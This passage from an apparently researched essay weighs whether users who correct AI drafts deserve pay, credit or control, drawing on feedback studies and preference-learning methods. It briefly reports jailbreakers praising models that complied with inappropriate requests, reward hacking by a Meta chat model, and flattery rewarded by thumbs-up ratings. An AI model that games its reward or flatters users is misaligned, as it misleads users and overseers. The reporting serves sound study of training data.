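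The choice between an open pool and a controlled one is hard. If anyone can use the pool, the largest companies can too, and they will probably gain more from it than a group of pharmacists with a small model. If the pool's members restrict access, as in the translators' commons that Moorkens and Lewis propose, they need contracts, lawyers, and ways to detect cheating and settle disagreements. If 60 of 100 members vote to license the pool to a company that wants to replace pharmacists, the other 40 have less control than an opt-out switch would have given them, unless they can withdraw their corrections before the company gets a copy.

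Members would also find it hard to control what their corrections are used for. A contract can forbid a company from using them for leaflets that no pharmacist checks. But if the company trains a general model on them, that model will serve both the hospital that has a pharmacist and the website that doesn't. The restriction works better if the company trains a separate model for the permitted use, but that costs more.

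The companies' terms also restrict where users can take their corrections. OpenAI forbids users to develop competing models with its output, and Anthropic forbids them to use its services for that purpose. A record of the pharmacist's edit contains ChatGPT's draft as well as her change. OpenAI can train on both, but she would break her agreement if she contributed both to a pool that trains a rival to ChatGPT, even though OpenAI's terms make her the owner of the draft. She can still contribute the explanation she typed herself. People who care about control have good reason to object, because users who can't take their corrections elsewhere can only choose whether this one company uses them.

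### Whether asking first would starve training

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, wants companies to let everyone opt out of training. EFF also accepts, in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), that AI tools tend to become more accurate and useful as they train on more information. Some supporters of user control go further and want companies to train only on corrections from people who opt in. The obvious objection is that hardly anyone would opt in.

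Defaults greatly affect how many people participate. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein reported that about 12% of Germans had agreed to donate their organs, in a system where people had to sign up, compared with more than 99% of Austrians, who counted as donors unless they objected. Germans and Austrians are unlikely to differ that much in what they want, so the default probably explains much of the gap. Defaults presumably also influence people who leave a training setting unchanged, so a high participation rate under an opt-out system is weak evidence that users have agreed in any serious sense.

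But a low rate may still be enough. If an assistant has 100 million users, 2% of them opt in, and each of those makes one useful correction a week, the company gets about 100 million corrections a year. Han and colleagues used a million examples to train their model of Love reactions. Anthropic's history also counts against the objection, since it built Claude into a leading assistant while training on ordinary chats only with permission. It later changed the policy and said that more data would improve Claude's coding and reasoning, so it evidently expected to gain something, but "starve" is still too strong a word.

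The objection is more serious for rare knowledge. If only 200 pharmacists have noticed a drug interaction and 2% of them opt in, the company hears from four. Filters might then discard those four corrections as mistakes, and patients could come to harm. There are precedents for putting patients first in such cases. England's cancer registry, for example, collects records without asking each patient, because gaps would make it less useful, though patients can opt out. But the registry works for the public, under rules that Parliament and regulators can change. An AI company that wants the same exemption would have to accept similar oversight and share what it learns about dangerous errors. Otherwise, it can find the 200 pharmacists and ask them, and probably pay them.

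### Whether it would skew training

People who opt in may also differ from people who don't. Suppose half of 1,000 users like short answers and half like long ones. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second opt in, the company hears from 50 people who like short answers and 150 who like long ones. A model trained on their corrections would learn to write long answers, although users as a whole are evenly split. If the company knows which group each person belongs to, it can adjust by counting each of the 50 three times, but it can't adjust for differences it doesn't know about.

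Projects that rely on willing contributors have had this problem. WildChat's researchers warned that their users probably came disproportionately from technical communities, because the chatbot was hosted on a site for AI developers. OpenAssistant was a 2023 project in which more than 13,000 volunteers wrote and rated conversations for an open dataset. Almost nine in ten of the contributors it surveyed were men.

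Current practices also skew the data. Excluding business accounts removes many of the hospitals, law firms and banks where people correct drafts most carefully, and ratings come from the small minority of users who press the rating buttons. An opt-in rule would add to this bias, but companies can correct part of it by inviting people from groups missing from the data. The added bias would be a poor reason to drop consent altogether, particularly if it mostly affects style.

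### Whether anyone reads the terms

Both sides cite the fact that almost nobody reads terms of service. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* cites an estimate that a person would need hundreds of hours to read the privacy policies they encounter, and its researchers had to go through six documents to work out what OpenAI alone did with chats. Sceptics conclude that online consent is a fiction, so switching the default from "On" to "Off" would only replace one unread setting with another.

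However, leaving the switch off by default makes sense because mistakes are then easier to put right. If the pharmacist ignores the switch, the company loses some corrections but can always ask her again, whereas if it were on by default, a stranger might read about her patient.

Pistilli and Trevelin worry that even a careful reader can't foresee everything a model might later produce from her data. Their example is a voice actor who agrees to narrate audiobooks and whose synthetic voice could then be used for political endorsements. This is a strong objection to relying on consent for voices and faces, but a weaker one for a corrected dose, whose later uses are fairly easy to guess. The pharmacist mainly needs to know whether the company will train on her edit, what else it will take from the conversation, how long it will keep the record, and whether she can get it back.

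A company could tell her most of that in two lines when she makes the correction. When she finishes the leaflet, the assistant could show her the changed sentence, without the patient's details, and ask whether it may use that sentence to improve leaflets for other people. She would see what she was giving away and could mention that the lower dose was only for a patient with bad kidneys. If the assistant asked after every edit, she would soon click "yes" or "no" without looking, so it would have to ask only about corrections that seemed important.

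## What knowledge and judgement corrections contain

When the pharmacist changed "twice" to "once", she supplied a fact that anyone can check in a reference book. She could make other changes to the same leaflet for different reasons. She might shorten the sentences because she likes short sentences, a personal preference that another pharmacist may not share. She might move the warning about grapefruit juice from the bottom to the top because she has watched many patients stop reading halfway down. That takes professional judgement, and she would probably struggle to write a rule for when a warning belongs at the top. Or she might delete a line that scolds patients for being overweight, even if it contains no factual error, because she thinks it is unacceptable for a pharmacy to speak to people like that.

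The view that users are already repaid is most convincing for the shorter sentences, which she wanted and got. The case for pay or credit is stronger for the dose, because she needed training to notice the error. It is probably strongest for moving the warning, because the company could look up the dose, but what she knows about patients may not have been written down anywhere. When she deletes the scolding line, she may care less about money or thanks than about having a say in how the assistant treats people, which is closer to the case for giving users control.

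### What a regeneration leaves out

If she had asked for a new leaflet instead of editing, the log would hold her request and two leaflets. If the new one had the right dose, shorter sentences, the warning at the top and no scolding, the log wouldn't show which of these changes she wanted. She may have liked the first leaflet and been curious about an alternative. A company with millions of regenerations could look for patterns, such as whether users stop asking for new versions once the sentences get shorter. But users also stop when they give up, and a wrong dose that hardly anyone notices would leave almost no pattern.

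A user who retypes a request may add very little to it. Jin and colleagues describe a user who asked for "some" prompts for designing phone wallpaper, then sent the same request with "Best" added. Another user asked for 20 creative ideas for a summer camp and then for 20 more. Jin and colleagues count this as a repeated attempt without feedback, though the user may have wanted a longer list.

*Reformulation*, or rewording a request, is just as ambiguous in production data from a creative assistant, reported in *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026). People using the assistant's chat reworded their requests more often than people searching its gallery (44.4% versus 33.1%), but this does not necessarily mean that the chat worked worse. Gallery users reworded a search because the results were irrelevant, whereas chat users mostly wanted to adjust something they had just received, for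 instance to make it bluer.

### How much users say in their replies

A typed reply can explain much more. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, took the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models. They removed the offensive and non-English ones, which left 223, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of these:

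| What the user does | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out a mistake and explains or corrects it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Points out a mistake and adds nothing | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises the answer | "Thank you!" | 9 |

These categories describe the form of a reply, not its content. "No, it's once a day" and "No, I wanted it vegan" both go in the row with 18 replies, though only the first supplies a fact.

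Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had a language model search all one million conversations for feedback, and it flagged about 174,000 pieces. Criticism was about 15 times as common as praise, which they suggest is because criticism can get the user a better answer, while thanks has less practical use. This supports the claim that people mostly correct a model for their own purposes. The total is rough, however. In the conversations that a person had already labelled, only 58 of the 134 pieces of feedback flagged by the same method were right.

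### What Liu and colleagues found

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used the same categories but labelled every user message after the first, in 75 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. LMSYS-Chat-1M users mostly came to test and compare models, while WildChat users mostly had everyday tasks. Feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M (Liu and colleagues dropped one conversation) and in 30 of 34 in WildChat. It also appeared in more than half of later messages. Very little of the feedback was praise.

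Other counts are far lower. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites one that found feedback in only 3.89% of about a million ChatGPT conversations. That figure is lower partly because it is a share of whole conversations, including very short ones. Liu and colleagues also define feedback broadly. They count a user's request for a label on a chart's y-axis as criticism, because the first chart lacked one. A company that wanted to pay for each correction would have to decide whether to pay for such requests.

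A payment scheme would also need a way to find the corrections. Two of the researchers labelled about half of the conversations separately and agreed fairly well. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.74 for labelling feedback as praise, criticism or neither, and 0.60 for the finer categories. The language model GPT-4o-mini did much worse. Even with improved instructions, it found only 35.9% of the feedback, and only 61.1% of what it flagged was feedback. A scheme that relied on it would have missed nearly two corrections in three, though newer models may do better.

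Praise was a poor guide to good answers. Liu and colleagues scored users' requests for toxicity with an automatic tool and found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than requests picked at random. When they read examples, they found users praising models for going along with inappropriate requests. Some people in LMSYS-Chat-1M were trying to *jailbreak* a model, or get around its safety rules, and encouraged it when it began to comply. A company that trained on all praise would reward some of the answers it least wants, and if it paid for praise, some of the money would go to the people who drew those answers out.

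In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were the best written on average, so users there may more often have been praising a good answer to a hard question. Criticism in either collection was seldom a complaint about safety rules. Models refused fewer than 3% of requests, and refusals were not noticeably more common before criticism.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether it helps to train on what the criticism said. From each collection, they took 20,000 conversations in which a user had criticised an answer, and had GPT-4o-mini answer the original requests again. In one version it saw only the request, and in the other it also saw the first answer and the criticism. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. The tests were MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complicated requests from real users. Higher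 scores are better:

| Model trained | Source of the conversations | MT-Bench, without and with the criticism | WildBench, without and with the criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.53, 6.68 | 28.7, 24.5 |
| Vicuna | WildChat | 6.38, 6.86 | 28.0, 23.4 |
| Mistral | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 5.87, 5.86 | 49.0, 41.5 |
| Mistral | WildChat | 5.77, 6.32 | 51.7, 31.8 |

Using the criticism helped in three of the four comparisons on short questions and hurt in all four on long ones. It left Vicuna's WildBench score below the 26.0 the model had before any of this training. Liu and colleagues suggest that people in WildBench mostly say clearly what they want, and that training on criticism teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes.

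These results support the view that the company owes users little, since a company may gain nothing by training on a large amount of unsorted criticism. They are weaker evidence about sorted criticism, or about edits in which the user wrote the right answer.

### Whether the criticism or the test was at fault

Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that the criticism was useful and that automatic judges had failed to see it. To show this, they planted errors in good answers. In one example, a command that should delete inactive users from a database lost its condition, so that it would delete every user. Then they asked a small model and a larger one to improve the answers, with different amounts of help:

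| What the model was told | Errors fixed by the small model | Errors fixed by the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.2% | 86.3% |
| That the answer was wrong | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| What was wrong | 65.9% | 92.8% |
| How to fix it | 80.8% | 95.6% |

So even a bare "that's wrong" has some value, though an explanation has much more. The larger model also needed less help, which suggests that a typical correction becomes less valuable as models improve. But in real conversations, users' criticism still raised the larger model's success rate from 70% to 89%.

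Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at the real cases in which only the answer written with the criticism had fixed the problem. An automatic judge should have preferred that answer every time, but it did so in only 34% of cases for the larger model's answers and 54% for the small model's. Judges seemed to favour improvements in style, and they often missed the errors that models couldn't fix without help. Liu and colleagues had also used automatic judges, so they may have underestimated how much the criticism helped.

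This reply doesn't overturn Liu and colleagues' training results, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models rewrite answers but did not train them. The figures for real conversations are also less certain than those for planted errors. A person who checked 65 of the real cases agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on whether the problem had been fixed (0.24 on the same agreement scale).

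Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that users supply information that the models lack and that companies could not get by having models check each other. If they are right, the case for paying or crediting users is stronger, because a company could not say that it would have found the mistakes anyway.

### Why a thumbs-up can mislead

Ratings are easier to collect than replies, and Meta tried using them to train the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a user would press thumbs-up, or would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found four biases in these predictions.

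Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a character's clarifying question. Suppose an assistant asks the pharmacist whether her patient has kidney trouble and then writes the right leaflet. If she rates only the leaflet, the ratings will favour an assistant that writes a long leaflet at once without asking about the kidneys.

Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, while exchanging thanks and saying good night. Training on those ratings rewards flattery, as OpenAI found with its 2025 update. The balance of praise and criticism differed between types of conversation, such as romantic role play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings from the type of conversation instead of the quality of the reply. The predictions also depended too much on the mood of earlier messages, so a poor reply could score well because the user was already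 happy.

Nie and colleagues therefore decided not to use these predictions as direct rewards. They expected *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They had seen the danger with their twelfth version, which real users engaged with less even though a scoring model trained on user traffic rated its replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons. They used the predictions only as extra scores for choosing which replies to train on, and relied mainly on the judgements of trained annotators.

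This weakens the case for paying users for each thumbs-up, because Meta had plenty of free ratings and still preferred annotators' judgements. But people usually chat with these characters for entertainment, and there is seldom a right answer. The same biases would matter much less for an edit that corrects a dose.

### Finished work and the record of editing

A *pull request* is a set of code changes that a programmer sends to colleagues for review. GitHub first tried to train its edit-prediction model on its own pull requests, which show what programmers changed. The model tended not to edit unfinished code, often suggested nothing, and did worse than a general-purpose model without the extra training. Training on recordings of staff volunteers' editing sessions worked much better. A small set of good recordings also produced better models than a larger, less carefully selected set.

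GitHub's explanation is that a pull request shows only the result. It leaves out the order in which the programmer made the changes, the attempts they abandoned, and nearly all the moments when they were right to leave the code alone. Suppose the pharmacist lowers a dose in the draft leaflet, looks at the patient's notes and changes it back. The printed leaflet is identical to the original draft, so a log of finished leaflets would suggest that she never questioned the dose. A recording would show both changes, but not what she read in the notes.

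This is good evidence that some professional judgement shows only in how people work. It supports the case for pay, since GitHub had to organise a special collection to get what it needed. It also supports the case for control, because a recording exposes much more than a finished leaflet. It could show the pharmacist's employer how often she hesitates and how many mistakes she makes before getting it right. The finished leaflet is probably the better record of the dose itself, because she may have typed the wrong number along the way.

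### Who corrects and who stays silent

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, mostly gave up. Several had not known they could tell the chatbot what was wrong.

The experienced users often stayed silent too. Many sent the request again, and one admitted doing so "out of sheer laziness". Others accepted a poor answer and fixed it themselves because that was faster, so their best corrections may never have reached a log. One held back because they were still learning from the chatbot's answers. Several knew that an answer was wrong but found it hard to explain why, as one would expect if professional judgement is hard to put into words.

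Some of this silence comes from the design of the product. In a second study, 20 people used both ordinary ChatGPT and a version that helped them give feedback, and they gave more and better feedback with the help. Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of these habits are, but experienced users plausibly supply far more than their share of corrections.

The angriest users may also be missing from the log because they stop using the model. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) found that messages expressing frustration with ChatGPT were among the strongest signs that a person would stop using it. If these users leave, their corrections stop too, and the people a model fails most often have the least influence on the next model.

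This is a problem for the idea that users as a group get better models in return for their corrections. If programmers send most of the corrections, later models may improve mainly at what programmers need, and a retired person who gave up rather than correct the model would gain little. Paying for each correction would not help this person, because the money would go to people who already know how to correct a model.

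### Whether users notice mistakes

Users can correct only what they notice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked a sample of 50 chatbot responses and found factual claims in 12 of them. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. But a user who knew a lot about Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up, and noticed the error.

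*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who trusted chatbots more, or were more familiar with them, were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. Sceptical and digitally literate people did better.

Polished work may also discourage checking. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compared ordinary conversations with those in which Claude produced something like a document or code. In the latter, users gave more detailed instructions, but the share who checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower, and the share who pointed out missing context was 5.2 points lower. The Decoder puts the sample at nearly 10,000 conversations, of which 12.3% included such work. Some users may have checked the work in ways Anthropic could not see, for example by running the code. The pharmacist's leaflet is polished in this way, so a busy pharmacist might miss the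 wrong dose.

Users may even praise a response when they haven't noticed its mistake. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. The share of thumbs-up ratings was higher than average in conversations where a user seemed to have adopted a false belief because of Claude. It was well below average where users had acted against their own values, often because they later regretted doing so.

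Kongsilp (2026) points out in *Learning through Discernment* that a user's reaction can't contain information the user didn't have. In one experiment, a small model handled requests from simulated customers, who could see the conversation but not whether the model had done the task. A second model read their reactions and picked the apparent successes for training. It read the reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples it picked were failures for which the customers had thanked the small model.

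Users also "correct" answers that were right. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* includes a user who told ChatGPT it was wrong because a friend had scored 84 out of 100. Other corrections catch real errors, and *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a student who noticed that ChatGPT had given the mean of some scores as 11 when it was about 12.167. A company can't tell which corrections are right by checking whether the model backed down. One person whom Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed complained that chatbots sometimes agree with users who are wrong.

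False corrections become a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose an assistant gets the dose right in 9,800 leaflets out of 10,000. Patients catch half of the 200 wrong doses, but they also wrongly change 2% of the right ones. That makes 100 good corrections and 196 bad ones, so about two-thirds of their corrections are wrong. If pharmacists catch 90% of the wrong doses and wrongly change only 0.1% of the right ones, they make 180 good corrections and about 10 bad ones, so only about 5% of their corrections are wrong.

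The numbers are invented, but they show why a company should want to know who made a correction. They also give it a reason to pay or credit people with relevant expertise rather than treat all users alike. A company that detaches corrections from users' accounts could still keep only a label such as "pharmacist".

### When users disagree

Counting votes is a poor way to settle a disagreement about a dose. If nine patients say a medicine is taken twice a day and one pharmacist says once, the company should look up the dose or ask another pharmacist.

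Users can have different preferences without any of them being wrong. Some programmers told GitHub that its edit suggestions came too eagerly, while others wanted them sooner and more often. GitHub concluded that there was "no universal preference". It chose a default that it thought would suit most people, added settings, and began looking at ways to adapt to each programmer. Adapting to individuals supports the view that users already get something back for their corrections, because a programmer who rejects suggestions could get an assistant that interrupts less. If GitHub only averaged everyone's reactions, some programmers' corrections would benefit people with the opposite preference.

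Experience can change which answers people approve of, even when the right answer can't be looked up. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), people rated answers to questions about mental health. Having been in therapy affected their ratings, while age, gender and education made no clear difference. This suggests that a company should ask about relevant experience before it relies on someone's level of education, though it doesn't show that people who had been in therapy judged better.

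Paid annotators disagree as well. Nie and colleagues had three annotators choose the more engaging of two replies, and trained a model to predict their choices. When they tested it against one annotator picked at random, training raised accuracy only from 59% to about 60% at best. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. Models trained on the conflicting choices did about as well as models trained only on unanimous ones. So disagreement made progress hard to measure but did not stop the model from learning. Nie and colleagues warn that tasks with factual answers may need stricter agreement.

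Disagreements about what is acceptable are harder, because they often follow differences between groups. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes 107,620 comments that people rated for toxicity. The raters' religious leaning, age and sexuality made the most difference to their scores. Suppose 80% of users are happy with a joke and the other 20% are the people it mocks. If the company goes by the majority, the assistant will keep telling the joke, and collecting more ratings won't show whether it should. The people it mocks have good reason to ask how the company weighed their objections, but little use for payment or thanks.

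## How models learn from edited text

The pharmacist's edit can train a model as an example to copy, as the better version in a pair with the draft, or as a rough measure of how bad the draft was. Misra and colleagues analysed all three methods mathematically and tested two.

In their notation, *x* is the context (here, the pharmacist's request), *y* is the model's draft, and *y′* is the text as she leaves it. The log holds *n* such triples, numbered by *i*. π is the model being trained, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it writes *y* in response to *x*. π₀ is the model that wrote the drafts, before any of this training.

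Suppose the draft says "Take one tablet twice daily with a glass of water", and the pharmacist changes the fourth word to "once".

### Copying the edited text

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to make this average as large as possible:

(1/*n*) Σ log π(*y′ᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

Here Σ means the sum over all *n* edits, and log is the natural logarithm. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per word. Suppose that after "Take one tablet" the model gives "once" a probability of 0.2. That word contributes log 0.2, or about −1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the contribution rises to about −0.22.

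This formula doesn't include the draft *y*, so it doesn't mark which word the pharmacist changed. This is less of a problem in practice because the model wrote the other nine words itself and probably gives them high probabilities already, so most of the room for improvement is in "once".

### Preferring the edited text to the draft

For preference learning, Misra and colleagues use a common method called *direct preference optimization*, or DPO. It compares how likely each text is now with how likely it was before training:

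*r*(*y*) = log( π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) )

A log-ratio of 2 means that training has made a text about 7.4 times as likely as it was, and a log-ratio of −1 means that it is now only about 0.37 times as likely. DPO makes this average as large as possible:

(1/*n*) Σ log σ( β*r*(*y′ᵢ*) − β*r*(*yᵢ*) )

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which serves as the model's probability that the edited text is better. The developer chooses β, a positive number, and a smaller β lets the model move further from π₀.

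Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and σ(0) is 0.5, which favors neither sentence. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-ratio of the "once" sentence to 2 and lowers that of the "twice" sentence to −1. The number inside σ is now 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3, and σ(0.3) is about 0.574. The *loss*, the negative logarithm of this probability, has fallen from about 0.693 to 0.554.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If they were −1 and −4, the loss would still be 0.554, although the correct sentence would be much less likely than before training. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that DPO can fail this way in a toy model that ignores word order. Probability moves away from the preferred text and towards texts containing only the words that most distinguish the preferred text from the rejected one. For the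 pharmacist's pair, that would be "once once once". Real models account for word order, but Misra and colleagues' models also tended to repeat themselves after preference learning.

One-word edits cause a further problem. Both versions begin "Take one tablet", so those words cancel out of the formula, but the words after the change don't. DPO therefore also lowers the probability of "daily with a glass of water" after "twice", though nothing is wrong with those words. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave the changed words in the rejected answer more weight and the shared words less. They wanted to stop a chatbot from going along with autistic children's wrong or evasive answers during therapy exercises, and they trained on 912 pairs of short replies written by language models. According to an expert, chatbots trained with ordinary DPO avoided this in 80% to 88% of test cases,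 depending on the model, and those trained with the weighted version did so in 89% to 93%.

*GAW-PO* (2026) also weights words individually. In its examples, the largest weights tend to fall where the mistake begins, and correctly copied drug names get small ones.

With these refinements, a small edit can be very good training material. *DCRM* (2025) rates a pair highly if the preferred answer is much better than the other but only slightly different from it. The pharmacist's pair fits this description if the scoring system gives the dose enough weight.

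### Using the amount of editing as a cost

The third method uses only the edit distance between the draft and the edited text:

*cᵢ* = Δ(*yᵢ*, *y′ᵢ*)

Edit distance can be measured as the number of words changed divided by the length of the text. Changing one word in a ten-word sentence gives a distance of 0.1. In a 200-word medicine leaflet, changing one word to correct a dose gives 0.005, while replacing every word of the leaflet's 20-word greeting gives 0.1. A company that paid users by the amount they changed would therefore pay 20 times as much for the greeting as for the dose.

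The log gives costs only for drafts that people have already edited, and a model in training keeps writing new ones. A developer therefore starts by training a second model, *f*, to predict the cost of any draft, by making this as small as possible:

(1/*n*) Σ ( *f*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) − *cᵢ* )²

Then the developer trains π to write drafts for which this is low on average:

*f̄*(*x*, *y*) + β log( π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) )

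The first term, *f̄*, is a deliberately pessimistic version of *f*. Many predictors may fit the log about equally well, and *f̄* uses whichever predicts the most editing. Otherwise the model might learn to write strange drafts that *f* wrongly predicts will need no editing, which would be a form of reward hacking. The second term penalizes the model for moving too far from π₀.

Misra and colleagues say that *f̄* is impractical to compute in general, and they didn't train a model this way. In their experiment, they used edit distance only to measure the results and to help choose between models trained by the other methods.

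### Thorough and light editing

The mathematical results for copying and preference learning depend on assumptions about how people edit. Users may make mistakes, but they must be more likely to turn a worse text into a better one than the reverse, by a ratio that matches how much better the text is. If an ideal model would write "once" nine times as often as "twice", users who see a "twice" draft must be nine times as likely to change it to "once" as users who see a "once" draft are to change it to "twice". Users must also have some chance of changing a draft directly into the best possible text.

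The first part of this assumption is about what happens to each draft, so it can hold even when most edits in a log are wrong. In the earlier example, patients correcting leaflets were 25 times as likely to fix a given wrong dose as to spoil a given right one, but most of their changes were bad because wrong doses were so rare. A company that turned every change into a pair would usually mark the wrong dose as better.

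Light editing does more harm to copying than to preference learning. Misra and colleagues prove that if users have an 80% chance of going straight to the best text, editing reduces the gap between the model's drafts and the ideal to at most a fifth of its original size. If the chance is 10%, as much as nine-tenths of the gap may remain. A model that copies the edited texts keeps whatever gap the users left, and collecting more edits of the same kind won't close it.

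Preference learning, which compares each draft with its edited version, can in theory teach a model to avoid faults that individual editors left in. Suppose a draft leaflet has a wrong dose, a warning that is easy to miss and a line that scolds the patient, and three hurried pharmacists each fix a different fault. If a model learns by copying their edited leaflets, every example has two faults. But each edited leaflet is still better than the draft, so the three pairs together show that all three changes are improvements. Preference learning does need a log of edits that covers the kinds of answers the model might give.

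### Results with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested these predictions using one language model, Qwen 3 32B, to simulate the user and a smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, to write the drafts. The simulated user had a hidden list of preferences for each kind of document, such as bullet points and brevity for one kind and a question-and-answer format for another. Thorough editors applied the whole list, and light editors applied a random part each time. For each kind of editor, the training log held 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails.

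Each trained model then handled 200 new requests, and Misra and colleagues repeated this three times. The editors in these tests were always thorough. The scores below are average edit distances divided by draft length, so lower is better. A score can exceed 1 if the user makes more changes than the draft has words.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, light editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, light editors |
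|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference learning | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results matched the prediction about light editing. Training models to copy the edited text nearly halved the amount of editing that summaries needed when the training edits were thorough, but barely helped when they were light. Preference learning did equally well on emails with light and thorough editors, but on summaries with thorough editors it did worse than no training.

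In the combined method, the developer multiplies the copying average by a chosen number λ, adds the preference average, and trains the model to raise the total. (The paper's formula minimizes the total, which must be a mistake.) This method was by far the best for summaries, probably because the copying part stops the edited text from becoming less likely, which can happen with preference learning alone.

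Combining did not give the best results on emails. With thorough editors it did about as well as preference learning, and with light editors it was hardly better than no training. Misra and colleagues suspect they chose λ poorly. They had picked the value that best predicted a held-out set of edits, which may not be the value that leads to the least editing. When they used a different language model as the test user, combining did best on emails with thorough editors (0.24, against 0.30 for preference learning) but still did worse with light editors (0.40 against 0.30).

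The last row of the table shows a more cautious approach. The software tracks how much users edit each trained model's drafts and mostly uses the model that needs the least editing, while occasionally trying the others. This approach never came first, but its largest gap from the best method in any column was about 0.08, compared with 0.15 for the combined method, 0.57 for copying and 0.87 for preference learning.

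After preference learning, alone or combined with copying, models often repeated the same text until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off every method's output once it began to repeat, and the scores would probably look worse if they hadn't. The hidden preferences were almost entirely about style, so the experiment shows that edits can teach a model to write bullet points for the right documents, but it is much weaker evidence that edits can teach a model facts, such as the correct dose of a drug.

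### Writing the preference down

Misra and colleagues took their two tasks from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024), which used edits without changing the model's weights. After each substantial edit, the paper's method, CIPHER, has a language model describe the preference that would explain it. When a new request arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier requests, merges up to five of their descriptions into one, and adds the result to the model's instructions.

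With GPT-4 playing the user over 200 rounds, CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Looking up similar requests was important, since two simpler methods that inferred one preference for every kind of document led to more editing of summaries than not learning at all. Similarly, a pharmacist might have to edit more if an assistant noticed that she likes short sentences in leaflets and then used them in her letters to doctors.

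Gao and colleagues avoided changing the weights partly because retraining a model for each of millions of users is expensive and might invalidate the safety testing that the original model had passed. Their approach also gives users more control. If CIPHER wrongly inferred that the pharmacist prefers all medicines to be taken once a day, she could read the note and delete it, which she can't do with a change to the weights.

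Software that treats every edit as a preference risks making that mistake. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a later system that helps people coordinate by email, avoids it by learning only from changes to an email's format and style and ignoring changes to content, such as dates. Under the same rule, the pharmacist's assistant would learn nothing from her dose correction. This is sensible for a personal assistant, but it means that the user's edits get her a more agreeable writing style, while her most important corrections can help only through general training. Other successors also focus on style. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes one, PROSE, which infers richer preferences from samples of the user's own writing.

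### Real people as editors

A simulated user doesn't get tired or have a patient waiting, as a doctor might, and it follows whatever preferences the researchers wrote. Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit some of CIPHER's summaries. These people left 60% of them unchanged, compared with 77% for a version that had been given the true preferences. But the researchers had told them which preferences to apply, so the test couldn't show how people edit when they follow their own.

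*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) reports a similar experiment with both simulated users and real people. The task was to adapt summaries of Wikipedia articles for an audience, such as young children watching television. The experiment tested two simplified ways of learning from edits. One showed the model the user's five previous edits, and the other kept a running list of inferred preferences. With GPT-4o as the user, both methods did better after a single edit than no learning did.

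With people, the first method brought no significant improvement. The second seemed to help, but everyone in that group appeared to be only cutting sentences, and Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither method was worth using. People's summaries for children averaged about 88 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 157 for simulated users. GPT-4o's style was more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made its preferences easier to infer.

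This is a good reason to distrust the size of the gains that Gao and colleagues and Misra and colleagues report, but it doesn't show that learning from real edits fails. Gröner and Chiou excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, for rushing or for leaving the first summary unchanged, which left only 30. Those 30 also had no use for the summaries, so they lacked the personal stake that Misra and colleagues expect to keep edits reasonably good. A pharmacist about to hand over a leaflet will probably check the dose more carefully than the participants checked their summaries, though she may be just as quick to leave a clumsy sentence alone.

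### Facts the model never saw

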